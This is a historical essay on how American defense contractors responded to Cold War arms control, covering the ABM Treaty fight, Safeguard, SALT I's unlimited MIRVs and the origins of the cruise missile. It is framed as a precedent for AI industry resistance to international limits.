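# Defense contractors and Cold War arms control as a precedent for AI industry resistance to international limits

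## Arms control treaties, weapons makers and the ways an industry can resist limits

An arms control treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits, bans or removes kinds of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several during the Cold War, and the best known covered nuclear missiles and defenses against them. Serious talk of such limits began in 1967. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that had restricted missile defenses for thirty years. Private companies designed and built most of the American weapons, and many towns depended on the contracts, so a treaty threatened jobs and profits. How those companies responded is relevant today because the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models may one day face international limits too.

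### The weapons and the reasons for limiting them

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead through space to a target more than 5,500 kilometers away in about half an hour. Submarines carry submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A missile's launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires it. Negotiators in the 1970s counted launchers because satellite photographs could show silos but not how many missiles a factory had made.

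An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor designed to destroy an incoming missile or warhead before it lands. Attackers had a cheaper counter, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which put several warheads on one missile, each able to strike a different target. The defender needs at least ten interceptors to stop a missile with ten warheads, and more if it also carries decoys. The heaviest Soviet missiles could carry as many as 40 decoys. A cruise missile is a pilotless, jet-powered weapon that flies to its target much more slowly than a ballistic missile, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack.

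Two enemies could both gain from limits because each relied on being able to retaliate. If one side builds a defense over its whole territory, the other must fear that a first strike will destroy most of its missiles and the defense will stop the rest, so it will build more. A ban on nationwide defenses removes that reason to build. The ABM Treaty of 1972 rested on this logic. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. Thomas Schelling, one of the main theorists of arms control, approved of the 1972 agreements. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts that he was unhappy by 1985 because negotiators had gone on arguing over numbers of weapons while accuracy, speed of delivery and warheads per target kept increasing.

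Stability of this kind was never the only motive. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies two others: disarmament, which aims to shrink arsenals and the institutions that depend on them, and advantage, which aims at terms that hurt the rival more than oneself. Maurer argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Cameron doubts that stability explains much of the history, and sees the agreements mainly as a way for the two superpowers to protect their joint dominance while Washington kept improving its arsenal to reassure its allies. The dispute matters for weapons makers because a government that wants advantage from a treaty will protect the programs in which it leads, and with them the contracts of the companies that do the work.

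Four agreements carry most of the story.

| Agreement | Signed | Object | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two ABM sites for each side, with 100 interceptors at each; one site from 1974 | In force from October 1972; the United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | A freeze on launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs | In force from October 1972, for five years |
| SALT II | 1979 | A ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers for each side | Never in force; President Carter withdrew it from the Senate's consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
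| INF Treaty | 1987 | Removal of land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | In force from 1988; the United States withdrew in 2019 |

The Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) shows how much room a limit can leave. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 1,054 ICBM silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could also have up to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, if each scrapped older launchers to make way for the new ones. These ceilings limited the number of launchers but put few restrictions on the missiles inside them. Both sides could modernize and replace their missiles, provided that they did not enlarge the silos significantly or convert launchers for light or older missiles to take modern heavy ones (Aerospace Corporation,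 2021). The freeze did not cover mobile ICBMs, because the Soviet Union held that it made no sense to freeze a weapon neither side had.

### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

A military service decides that it needs a weapon and invites firms to propose designs. The Pentagon then gives the main contract to one firm, the prime contractor, which is responsible for the whole weapon and hires subcontractors for the engines, the guidance system, the electronics and many smaller parts. The Pentagon is practically the only buyer of strategic missiles, a situation economists call monopsony. A firm that loses the competition cannot sell its missile to anyone else, so the Pentagon holds most of the power before it awards the contract. Afterwards the winning firm's position improves, because the government has paid for one design and would lose years by starting again with another.

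Congress funds weapons programs one year at a time, so a weapon that takes a decade to develop and build must survive about ten rounds of budget votes. Each round gives opponents a chance to cut the program and gives the firm a reason to maintain support in Congress. Subcontracts help it do so, whether the prime contractor chose its suppliers for their location or simply for their prices, because a program that buys parts in thirty states supports the jobs of voters in all of them.

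In *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process*, Rock (1986), an officer writing for the US Army War College, examined contractors' lobbying, the movement of staff between government and industry, and the Pentagon's own courting of Congress. He judged that concern for jobs in the home district might outweigh all of them. His example was the A-7 attack plane, which stayed in the budget for years although the Air Force did not want more.

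### Senate consent

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present and voting, while a budget vote needs a majority. As Arthur Rynearson explained in an interview on the Senate's website, the Senate gives or withholds consent to a treaty rather than ratifying it, and the president may not ratify without that consent.

If all 100 senators vote on a treaty, 67 must agree, so 34 can stop it. If only 90 vote, 31 are enough. Every state has two senators whatever its population, so the 34 could come from as few as 17 states. On paper, an industry can block a treaty more easily than it can get a new missile funded, because blocking takes a little over a third of one house, once, while for funding it has to help assemble a majority in both houses every year.

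Opponents can also act against a treaty before the final vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the president sends the treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may recommend it, report it unfavorably or take no action. If the committee doesn't act, the treaty stays there from one Congress to the next. On the floor, senators can attach reservations and other conditions to the resolution of consent by a simple majority.

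The Senate has seldom rejected arms control agreements outright. Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, counted around 20 agreements affecting American weapons or military activities over sixty years and found one rejection, of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. On three other occasions, the Senate did not vote when it would probably have rejected the agreement. The first was SALT II. The second was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and was delayed nearly 15 years longer than planned because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests from afar. The third was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which passed in 1997 by 74 to 26 after a postponement, with nearly 30 conditions attached. Woolf names verification and the Soviet build-up among the obstacles and does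 not mention contractors, but her account is only a couple of pages long, so the omission proves little.

The two-thirds rule also does not apply to every agreement, so the number of opponents needed to defeat a limit depends partly on its legal form. In 1972 the State Department recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate for consent. It recommended sending the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which requires ordinary majorities, because that agreement was limited in scope and duration.

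### The military-industrial complex and the iron triangle

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former five-star general, made the most famous statement about the political power of arms makers in his farewell address of January 17, 1961. He warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", by which he meant the large standing military and the permanent arms industry that supplied it. Their scale worried him. According to the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and yearly military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations.

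People who quote Eisenhower's warning often leave out that he recognized an "imperative need" for the arms industry. He wanted it watched but did not want to abolish it. He also called disarmament a continuing imperative and said he was disappointed by how little of it he had achieved, but he did not blame the industry for that and gave no example of its influence. Responsible Statecraft's *Time to Retire the Phrase ‘Military Industrial Complex’* points out that he also did not mention the part played by Congress.

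Gordon Adams, an analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, added Congress to Eisenhower's account. In *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, Adams (1981) examined eight of the most powerful contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Rockwell International, and described an "iron triangle" of firms, the Pentagon and Congress. People and money circulate among the three, and the result, in a phrase that Rock quotes, "excludes outsiders and alternative perspectives". This is a stronger claim than Eisenhower's because it includes a mechanism that researchers can look for.

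Rock's essay gives examples of contractors' ties to the Defense Department and Congress. In the early 1980s about 540 military retirees and senior civilians a year moved from the department to its contractors, and about 25 moved the other way. These figures include only people who reported the move, and a 1975 study had found that a third of those who should have reported did not. In 1977 government auditors examined the books of ten large contractors and found that Martin Marietta had claimed $181,000 for building rapport with members of Congress. One senator's defense adviser kept advising him while on the payroll of General Dynamics, and the senator became a leading advocate of that firm's FB-111 bomber.

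All of this shows that companies had access, but not that they changed decisions. Both camps cite timing as evidence. Believers in the triangle point out that officials and company specialists define a new weapon long before most members of Congress have heard of it. Rock reports the opposite reading, that by the time a program is big enough for Congress to notice, it has already beaten its rivals inside the Pentagon, and the company can influence little beyond the number that Congress buys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Military-Industrial Complex?* (1988) rejected the whole idea and called the complex one of the great myths of modern times, although the magazine belongs to an association that exists to support the Air Force and is hardly neutral. Maurer records a more serious objection, that arms industries may grow in response to political conflicts between states and do little to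 cause them. If so, a treaty's success depends mainly on the conflict, and the industry usually has only a small effect.

Both theses are about buying weapons, and extending them to treaties takes a further step. An industry could be very good at winning money for missiles and still have no influence over a president who has decided to trade some of them away. The extended claim can at least be tested, for example against recorded votes in Congress.

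### Four outcomes to look for

If arms makers did have power over limits, it could take several forms, which people who speak loosely of "industry resistance" tend to conflate.

The simplest outcome is that the industry blocks the limit. Showing this would require more than a failed treaty. There would also have to be evidence that firms worked against the treaty and that senators would otherwise have voted for it. SALT II failed, but Soviet troops had just entered Afghanistan, and Woolf thinks the treaty probably lacked the votes even before that because of Soviet strength and its own perceived weaknesses.

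An industry can also accept a limit and shift to work that the limit does not cover. This substitution requires no lobbying. A government may openly count on it, as the United States did with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Cameron relates that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate the treaty could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground. Both sides can fully comply with such a treaty and still compete in the work it allows.

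A side payment is a benefit, such as a new weapons program, that a government gives a group in return for accepting an agreement. Cameron writes that further advances in the American arsenal persuaded some skeptical hawks, who were politicians and officials, that the country could still defend its interests under the treaties. The firms that built the new weapons also gained, but that does not mean anyone was buying their consent. A side payment is also easy to mistake for substitution, since the same new missile could be either. It is a side payment only if someone withheld support and then gave it in return for the program, and only the record of the negotiations can settle that.

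Finally, the industry may outlast the limit and help to undo it. A company that keeps its engineers and research contracts while the limit is in force is ready when the politics change. The end of the ABM Treaty at least fits this pattern. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, the United States left on June 13, 2002, and within days work began in Alaska on a test site that the treaty had forbidden, part of a $64 billion missile defense program. Contractors plainly stood to gain, but whether they helped bring about the withdrawal is harder to establish. If they mostly waited and then collected the contracts, the case would support Adams much less than if they had pushed for withdrawal.

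## The fight over missile defense and the ABM Treaty, 1967 to 1976

The ABM Treaty stopped most of a weapons program that private companies had worked on for seventeen years. The Senate had let deployment go ahead only three years earlier, after one tied vote and another decided by two votes. Contractors had good reason to resist the treaty, so it is a useful test of whether they could protect their work from arms control.

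### How President Johnson came to announce a light system

Bell Laboratories' work on missile defense began in March 1955, when an Army colonel asked the company, AT&T's research arm, to study defenses against future air threats, including ICBMs (Bell Laboratories, 1975). Its engineers designed Nike-Zeus, which decoys could defeat, and then Nike-X, which added a fast short-range interceptor and better radars. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy paid for the research but refused to deploy anything.

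In 1965 the Army and Bell Laboratories proposed a national missile defense system, meant mainly to counter China, which had tested its first nuclear device the year before. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended against it in a report that has since been declassified (reproduced in Burr, 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*). The panelists expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles and decoys, and they thought a cheaper system would work just as well against China. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted their main arguments.

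McNamara doubted that any defense could protect cities from a large Soviet attack. In 1967 he set out two possible systems, and Time's *The ABM* reported his estimates. Without a defense, up to 120 million Americans might die. A $12.2 billion system might reduce that to 40 million, and a $21.7 billion one to 30 million. These estimates assumed that Soviet forces would not change after 1967, but McNamara was certain they would.

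The political pressure for an ABM system came from Soviet deployment, Congress, the military and the coming election. The Soviet Union had begun to install a system around Moscow. In 1966 Congress voted money for an American one that the administration had not requested, and McNamara did not spend it. In January 1967 President Johnson told Congress that he would first seek talks with Moscow, and he put about $375 million in the budget in case they failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, kept pressing for deployment. On September 14 Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make the lack of a missile defense an issue in the 1968 election.

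Four days later, in San Francisco, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light system. He spent the first fourteen pages of the speech explaining that the arms race had made neither side safer, and then turned to a new weapon. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (1972) found this speech the most puzzling event of the affair. Halperin had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense at the time and knew some of the story at first hand, but he admitted to guessing at some officials' positions.

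The Army later called the system Sentinel. Its main purpose was to stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch, and it would also give some protection to the silos of Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Burr thinks this limited purpose let McNamara avoid provoking Moscow while the Joint Chiefs could hope to expand the system later. According to Halperin, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the president's science advisers played no major role in the decision. Their exclusion resembles Adams's closed triangle, except that the people left out were also part of the government.

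### What the contractors built and what AT&T wanted

AT&T had the central role. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, was the prime contractor, and Bell Laboratories ran nearly all the research and development. McDonnell Douglas built Spartan, a long-range interceptor with a five-megaton warhead that would explode above the atmosphere. Spartan was an extension of the Zeus missile, and *Chronology of the Development* records that the firm's predecessor, Douglas Aircraft, had helped write the first Nike-Zeus study. Martin Marietta built Sprint, a much faster missile with a small nuclear warhead, for targets that Spartan missed. General Electric built the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, which would detect warheads as they came over the North Pole, and Raytheon built the Missile Site Radar, which would track them at closer range. At the peak, several thousand people were designing and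 developing the final system, according to Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*.

Halperin did not think these companies decided much. He judged that they supplied arguments to officials who already supported an ABM system and helped arouse concern in Congress. Their effect on Congress may have mattered more than he allowed, since Burr names congressional pressure as one of the two forces that moved Johnson. Halperin worked in the Pentagon, so he was better placed to see the arguments contractors made there than what their representatives did on Capitol Hill.

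Halperin also found it odd that AT&T, the prime contractor, was eager for the contract, since it depended on defense work much less than most firms that led large weapons programs. His explanation is that AT&T used its part in air and missile defense to help prevent an antitrust suit that would have separated Bell Laboratories and Western Electric from the Bell telephone system. If the armed forces needed the combined company, the Pentagon had a reason to oppose its breakup.

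AT&T had also managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory since 1949, without profit or fee, at President Truman's request, according to Furman in *Establishing the Legal Framework for the Interaction of Science, Government, and Industry*. Furman describes this as a service in the national interest, which does not confirm the antitrust motive but does show that earnings alone cannot explain AT&T's weapons work. The protection from antitrust action did not last. The Justice Department sued to break up AT&T in November 1974, while the company's engineers were finishing the one remaining ABM site.

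If Halperin is right, AT&T's interest in the program differed from that of an ordinary missile maker. AT&T needed to remain useful to the Pentagon, and a treaty that reduced the number of sites threatened that usefulness much less than it threatened interceptor sales.

### Scientists and suburban residents

On November 15, 1967, the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for Sentinel sites, and eight of them were near major cities. The Spartan interceptor could reach targets about 400 miles away, so the sites did not have to be near cities. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), Princeton's online copy of a book chapter from the 1970s, attributes the choice to John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, and his deputy. Foster wanted to keep the option of a large system against Soviet missiles, and putting interceptors next to cities made sense only for that purpose.

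Until then, most educated Americans had ignored the debate about nuclear strategy. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* (2019), another chapter of the same book, explains that the weapons had seemed remote. Now the Army proposed to keep hydrogen bombs in the suburbs.

In Seattle, the Army wanted to build a missile defense site at Fort Lawton, an old base that the city had planned to turn into a park. Scientists at the University of Washington briefed the mayor and helped a coalition that included the Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Senator Henry Jackson had long been one of the strongest supporters of missile defense, but he helped the coalition persuade the Army to move the site to Bainbridge Island, where residents also opposed it.

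Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, learned of the plan from a local newspaper in October 1968. They studied the subject for two weeks and then went to the press. In Westchester, a suburb whose town dump was a possible site, nearly 400 people came to a meeting, and all but about 25 voted against the missiles. The Army switched to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, and sent the general in charge of Sentinel, who told residents that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen. The physicists handed out maps of the sixty square miles that such an explosion would flatten and burn. They also read out the government's own admission, in its handbook on nuclear weapons, that such an accident was always possible. An Army publicity team toured the county for about a month and then gave up.

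The largest confrontation was in Reading, Massachusetts, where more than 2,000 people attended an Army briefing. A former Army research official who was there wrote to Foster the next morning that, if the meeting was typical of the country, Congress might well have to cancel the system. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, nearly all hostile. Representative Chet Holifield of California, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and lived half a mile from one of the proposed sites, also began to express doubts.

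Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, halted the work at the end of February 1969. On March 14 Nixon announced that the sites would move away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard, and made defending Minuteman its main purpose.

Rock had argued that members of Congress protect weapons programs for the sake of jobs at home. Here local interests worked against the program, because residents feared for their safety and the value of their houses. But once the missiles were going to Montana and North Dakota, Jackson supported them again, since he could now do so without annoying anyone in Seattle. Many of the scientists thought they had won very little, because they cared more about the arms race than about accidents, and Nixon had just made an ABM system easier to build.

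They did make one lasting gain in Congress, which had usually accepted the Pentagon's judgment on such weapons. After the protests, many members decided to examine this one for themselves.

### The Senate votes of 1969 and 1970

Nixon wanted twelve sites, but in 1969 he asked for only the first two, at Minuteman bases in Montana and North Dakota. Laird told doubters that building these two was the way to find out whether the system worked. Time put the disputed funding at $759.1 million, out of a military bill of more than $20 billion.

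The Senate voted on two amendments on August 6. One opponent said a substitute offered by Margaret Chase Smith of Maine would remove all money for an ABM system. The version that came to a 50–50 vote exempted research on any other ABM system, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, so it would have stopped only Safeguard. The tie defeated the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it.

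The second amendment, by Philip Hart of Michigan and John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, failed 49 to 51. It would have allowed research and development to continue away from the proposed sites but, according to Voteview's entry for Vote 55, would have barred both deployment and the purchase or preparation of land. One senator changing sides would have passed Smith's amendment, and two would have passed this one. The next day the Senate voted 27 to 70 against a compromise that would have continued the program without buying operational missiles, according to Voteview's entry for Vote 56.

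Harry Byrd of Virginia explained his vote for deployment in a speech in the Congressional Record (1969). He had doubts about the system and noted that scientists disagreed about whether it would work. He supported it anyway, partly because it would take years to build and partly because Nixon believed it would strengthen his position in arms talks with Moscow. Jackson rose to praise the speech. A senator would hardly have admitted on the floor that he wanted to please contractors, but Byrd also wanted to cut $2 billion from the same bill, which does not suggest that he was looking after the arms industry in general.

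In 1970 the administration asked for a third site in Missouri and for preliminary work on five more. This angered senators who had accepted Laird's promise to test the system first. The Armed Services Committee approved two more sites at Minuteman bases and refused the four intended mainly for defense against China. Cooper then tried to remove the $322.2 million for additional sites but lost 47 to 52 on August 12, according to Voteview's entry for Vote 483. Before that fight ended, a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American negotiator at SALT claimed that the expansion was essential to the talks.

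Political scientists later used votes like these to test whether defense contracts swayed senators. The public arguments show that by 1970 the administration was asking for an ABM system partly so that it could negotiate about it.

### Why the treaty passed by 88 to 2

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on May 26, 1972. It allowed each side two ABM sites, one near its capital and one near an ICBM field. It also restricted radars and allowed 15 more launchers at test sites. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty unanimously, and the Senate consented to ratification on August 3, according to an Army historian's account in *SMDC History* (Lang 2017).

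Blocking the treaty required 31 votes, but only two senators opposed it, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama. They called it immoral to give up an available means of protecting the population. Allen may also have had a local reason, because the Army ran the Safeguard program from Huntsville, Alabama.

The president's support explains much of the result. About half the Senate had already voted against Safeguard, and the treaty gave those senators most of what they wanted. Many of the others had defended the system as something to bargain with, and Nixon had made the bargain. Burr's documents show that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had wanted to keep spending on Safeguard in 1970 even if it was flawed, partly so that it could be used in bargaining. After the treaty, Deputy Defense Secretary Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements.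 The bargaining argument had helped the contractors for two years, but it counted against them once the treaty was signed.

Technical doubt is a weaker explanation by itself, because senators had heard the same doubts in 1969 and 1970 and the program had survived. The doubts were serious. In January 1970 a member of Kissinger's staff told him that Pentagon analysts expected an all-out Soviet attack to overwhelm Safeguard and leave only a handful of Minuteman missiles. Later that year a Pentagon review committee, whose chairman headed a research institute with ABM contracts, concluded that a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman was possible. Burr adds that even the companies that designed the system believed its radars could not tell warheads from decoys. Bell Laboratories later maintained that Safeguard had met its specifications on schedule. Both claims can be true, since a system can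 meet its specifications and still fail against good decoys.

Doubts about missile defense mattered mostly through their effect on the budget. In 1971 the Armed Services Committee refused even to give the administration the option of a site to defend Washington. *Stopping Sentinel* reports that Laird testified he had gone along with the treaty because three and a half years of trying had convinced him that Congress would never authorize the full system. Laird had an obvious interest in making it seem that the treaty gave up little, but the committee's decisions support his account. Even without the treaty, the contractors were unlikely to get most of the sites it took from them.

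The permitted sites also limited the contractors' losses. Western Electric and its subcontractors could finish the North Dakota site, and for a while they could hope for a second one at Washington. The treaty still allowed some research and testing, which became important much later, when missile defense returned and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Other contracts are harder to assess. The companies that built the missiles and radars had many other customers in the Pentagon, and the Interim Agreement still allowed work on offensive missiles. The administration also promised new weapons in 1972. All this could have made the treaty easier for the industry to accept, but nothing in Burr's documents or in Halperin's account of the earlier decision shows that it was a side payment.

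The most convincing explanation is that Nixon sponsored the treaty and Congress refused to pay for more missile defense. Contractors had been useful allies to officials who wanted an ABM system. When those officials changed their minds, the companies had neither the majority in Congress needed to fund more defenses nor the votes of more than a third of the Senate needed to block the treaty.

### North Dakota and Montana

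The contractors lost even some of the missile defense work that the treaty allowed. The Joint Chiefs and the administration at first favored a site around Washington, but Lang writes that the administration quietly dropped the idea amid opposition from Congress and the public. When the limit fell to one site per country in 1974, the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow and the United States kept its site in North Dakota.

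The 1972 ABM Treaty had already ruled out the Montana site by allowing each country to defend only one ICBM field. The large radar east of the town of Conrad was only partly built, and its remains are still there. Crews demolished the unfinished Missile Site Radar and buried it.

The North Dakota complex, near the town of Nekoma, had 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints, the 100 interceptors the treaty permitted. It began operating on April 1, 1975 and reached full capacity on October 1. The House of Representatives voted to close it the next day. According to Burr, Congress had learned that the Army planned to stop operating the site. President Ford's administration wanted to keep it open but could not. Burr considers this the first time that Congress ended a nuclear weapons program on its own initiative. The Army shut the site down in February 1976.

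The closure affected the people who had worked on Safeguard in different ways. Most of the development work was done far from North Dakota. Engineers tested the software in Madison, New Jersey, and fired the interceptors from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, while designers moved between the laboratories and the field sites. By October 1975 Bell Laboratories had finished its work on Safeguard and written a history of the project. Its engineers could return to telephones, AT&T's main business.

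The people of Nekoma had no such alternative nearby. The town of Cavalier was luckier, because the military kept using the Perimeter Acquisition Radar near it, which the Space Force still operates. The missile complex at Nekoma stood empty for decades. A Hutterite farming colony bought it at auction in 2012 for $530,000, and in 2020 the county's job development authority paid $462,900 for part of the property, including the concrete pyramid that had held the complex's radar. Two years later a data center company acquired the pyramid.

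## What SALT left unlimited: multiple warheads and cruise missiles

The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, took almost no work away from American contractors. It froze launchers but did not limit warheads, accuracy, bombers or cruise missiles, and work on all of these continued. In *The SALT Process*, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1979), who was dismayed to learn how little the talks had limited, compared the effect of such agreements to a stream that speeds up in a narrow channel. If he was right, a limit on one weapon can spur the buildup of another, and companies that build both have little reason to resist the limit.

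### Three warheads in one silo

The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers in 1972, 54 for old Titan missiles and 1,000 for Minuteman missiles. With one warhead on each missile, the Minuteman force would carry 1,000 warheads. If the Air Force put the Minuteman III, which carries three separately aimed warheads, in 550 of the silos, those silos would hold 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The other 450 silos would still hold one each, so the Minuteman total would rise to 2,100 without any new launchers.

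In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office gave nearly the same figures, about 1,100 warheads rising to about 2,100. The notes added that MIRVs on the rest of the Minuteman force would supply nearly 1,000 more. That figure also fits, since two extra warheads in each of 450 silos make 900.

The number of warheads per launcher rose more at sea. The United States had 656 launch tubes on 41 submarines, or 16 on each. The new Poseidon missile carried ten warheads, so one submarine could aim at 160 targets and still count as 16 launchers.

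The American delegation had tried to include MIRVs in the talks. It proposed limits on testing and deployment, because each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance. The Soviet Union proposed limits on production and deployment but refused the on-site inspections needed to check what factories were making. Each proposal suited the side that made it. A limit on testing would have stopped the Soviet MIRV program near its start. The Americans were already building MIRVs, while the Soviet Union had still not tested one during the later SALT II talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

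Soviet designers also found gaps in the agreement's limits. In the negotiating statements that the Aerospace Corporation reprints, the two sides agreed that modernization could increase a silo's dimensions by 10 to 15 percent. If a silo's width and depth both grow by 15 percent, its volume grows by about half. The United States also wanted to define the "heavy" missiles that neither side could add. The Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition, so the Americans announced their own.

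The Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11 missile with the SS-19, which was much larger but fitted into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. When the State Department raised the matter, Soviet officials replied that nothing in the agreement prevented the change. Moynihan admitted that they were right.

In July 1979 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Perry was defending SALT II, so he had no motive to exaggerate SALT I's failure. Moynihan put the Soviet total in 1979 at about 5,000, which implies about 2,000 in 1972. The United States had started with more warheads and kept a lead of roughly the same size, while the Soviet total more than doubled.

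The extra warheads also made a first strike look more attractive. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. Two hundred missiles with ten accurate warheads each could send two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes fear of such a strike as central to American planning after 1972. The Joint Chiefs thought the strike extremely unlikely, and the Air Force, which operated the Minutemen, considered the danger grossly exaggerated. The fear nevertheless became the main argument for another new weapon, the MX missile.

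### The price of the Pentagon's support

Eleven days after the signing, Defense Secretary Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused money for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Secretary of State William Rogers, who was about to testify to the Senate, asked Nixon how to handle this. In the Office of the Historian's transcript of the tape, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, Rogers says Laird's conditions were the new B-1 bomber and Trident, a submarine with a longer-range missile.

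Nixon wanted both weapons, but he did not want to make the agreements depend on them. He feared a fight with Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Rogers, by contrast, feared that Senator Henry Jackson would delay approval until he had seen the defense budget. They decided to say that the agreements and the weapons each deserved support on their own merits. Nixon thought Laird had been too threatening but explained that Laird was "talking to his constituency". On June 22 Nixon told a press conference that Laird was right about the need for the weapons, because Brezhnev had made clear that he would go ahead with every program the agreement did not control.

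Laird had, in effect, publicly demanded new strategic weapons in return for supporting SALT I. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the bargain in the television program *The United States and SALT* (1979). He said that the imbalance in SALT I had worried him deeply, but that he supported the agreement because Nixon had firmly committed himself to modernizing the strategic forces, including Trident, the B-1, the cruise missile and the MX. Moorer was speaking seven years later, when SALT II was in dispute, and may have made the bargain sound neater than it was. But the Department of Defense history also records that the Joint Chiefs' agreement to SALT depended on continued research and development of new offensive weapons.

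The military received a side payment in 1972, but it was smaller than Moorer's list suggests, because Trident and the B-1 were already in development. Laird asked Congress to speed up Trident and keep funding the B-1. The only new program he requested was the cruise missile.

It is less clear whether the administration needed to make concessions. *SALT's Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) reports that the Interim Agreement, like the ABM Treaty, drew only two opposing votes, although Laird and Moorer had written memos full of reservations. That margin suggests Nixon could have managed without their support. But senators voted after Laird, the defense secretary, and Moorer, the country's top military officer, had endorsed the agreements, and open opposition from both men would have given doubters backing to vote no.

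Jackson's amendment to the Interim Agreement instead called for equal forces on both sides in the next treaty. It could not force senators to reject an unequal treaty later, but any new treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon's officials regarded Jackson as the senator who mattered most, and Nixon let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs at the next round of talks.

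Equality could have brought contractors more work or less. Officials preparing for SALT II counted about 2,200 American missile launchers and bombers and 2,500 Soviet ones. The two sides could meet at the higher figure if the United States built 300 more, or at the lower one if the Soviet Union scrapped 300. Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay for the first or that Moscow would accept the second. Jackson's amendment did not order a weapon from anyone, although it is easy to suspect him of looking after Boeing, which was based in Washington, the state he represented.

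Congress also adopted an amendment by Senator Alan Cranston that urged the president to seek mutual decreases in weapons of mass destruction. The amendment carried no sanction, and no officials' pay depended on it. Seven years later, in a speech reprinted in the FAS Public Interest Report's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), Senator George McGovern cited it as proof that calling for reductions in the abstract achieved little.

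The weapons that Laird wanted meant years of work for a few prime contractors. Lockheed made the Trident missile, General Dynamics the submarine that carried it, and Rockwell International the B-1 bomber. Boeing, which already assembled Minuteman missiles, later competed with General Dynamics for the cruise missile. None of these companies comes up in Nixon's talk with Rogers and Kissinger or in the summit briefing notes. This is weak evidence that they weren't involved, since a company would have lobbied the armed services and Congress before the president. But according to the notes, the agreements affected no American offensive program then under way, which is a simpler explanation for why the companies don't appear.

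### How the cruise missile found a use

New American strategic weapons usually followed a long debate about what they were for and how many the country needed. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, found that the cruise missile appeared abruptly, without such a debate, within a month of the signing. He attributed its appearance mainly to Laird and to John Foster, the Pentagon research director who had wanted Sentinel interceptors next to cities. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup. Foster wanted a small, low-flying weapon in case Soviet air defenses could one day shoot down ballistic warheads. Huisken found neither man's case convincing.

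The talks gave the United States another reason to develop cruise missiles. The Soviet Navy had them, and early in SALT I the Soviet delegation refused to discuss them. American officials concluded that Moscow would keep refusing until the United States had similar weapons to trade.

Ballistic missiles had replaced long-range cruise missiles in the late 1950s. By 1972 designers could make a far better cruise missile. The submarine version was 20 feet 3 inches long and 21 inches wide, so it fit in a torpedo tube. It flew at about 530 miles an hour, less than 200 feet above the ground, and looked about as large on radar as a seagull.

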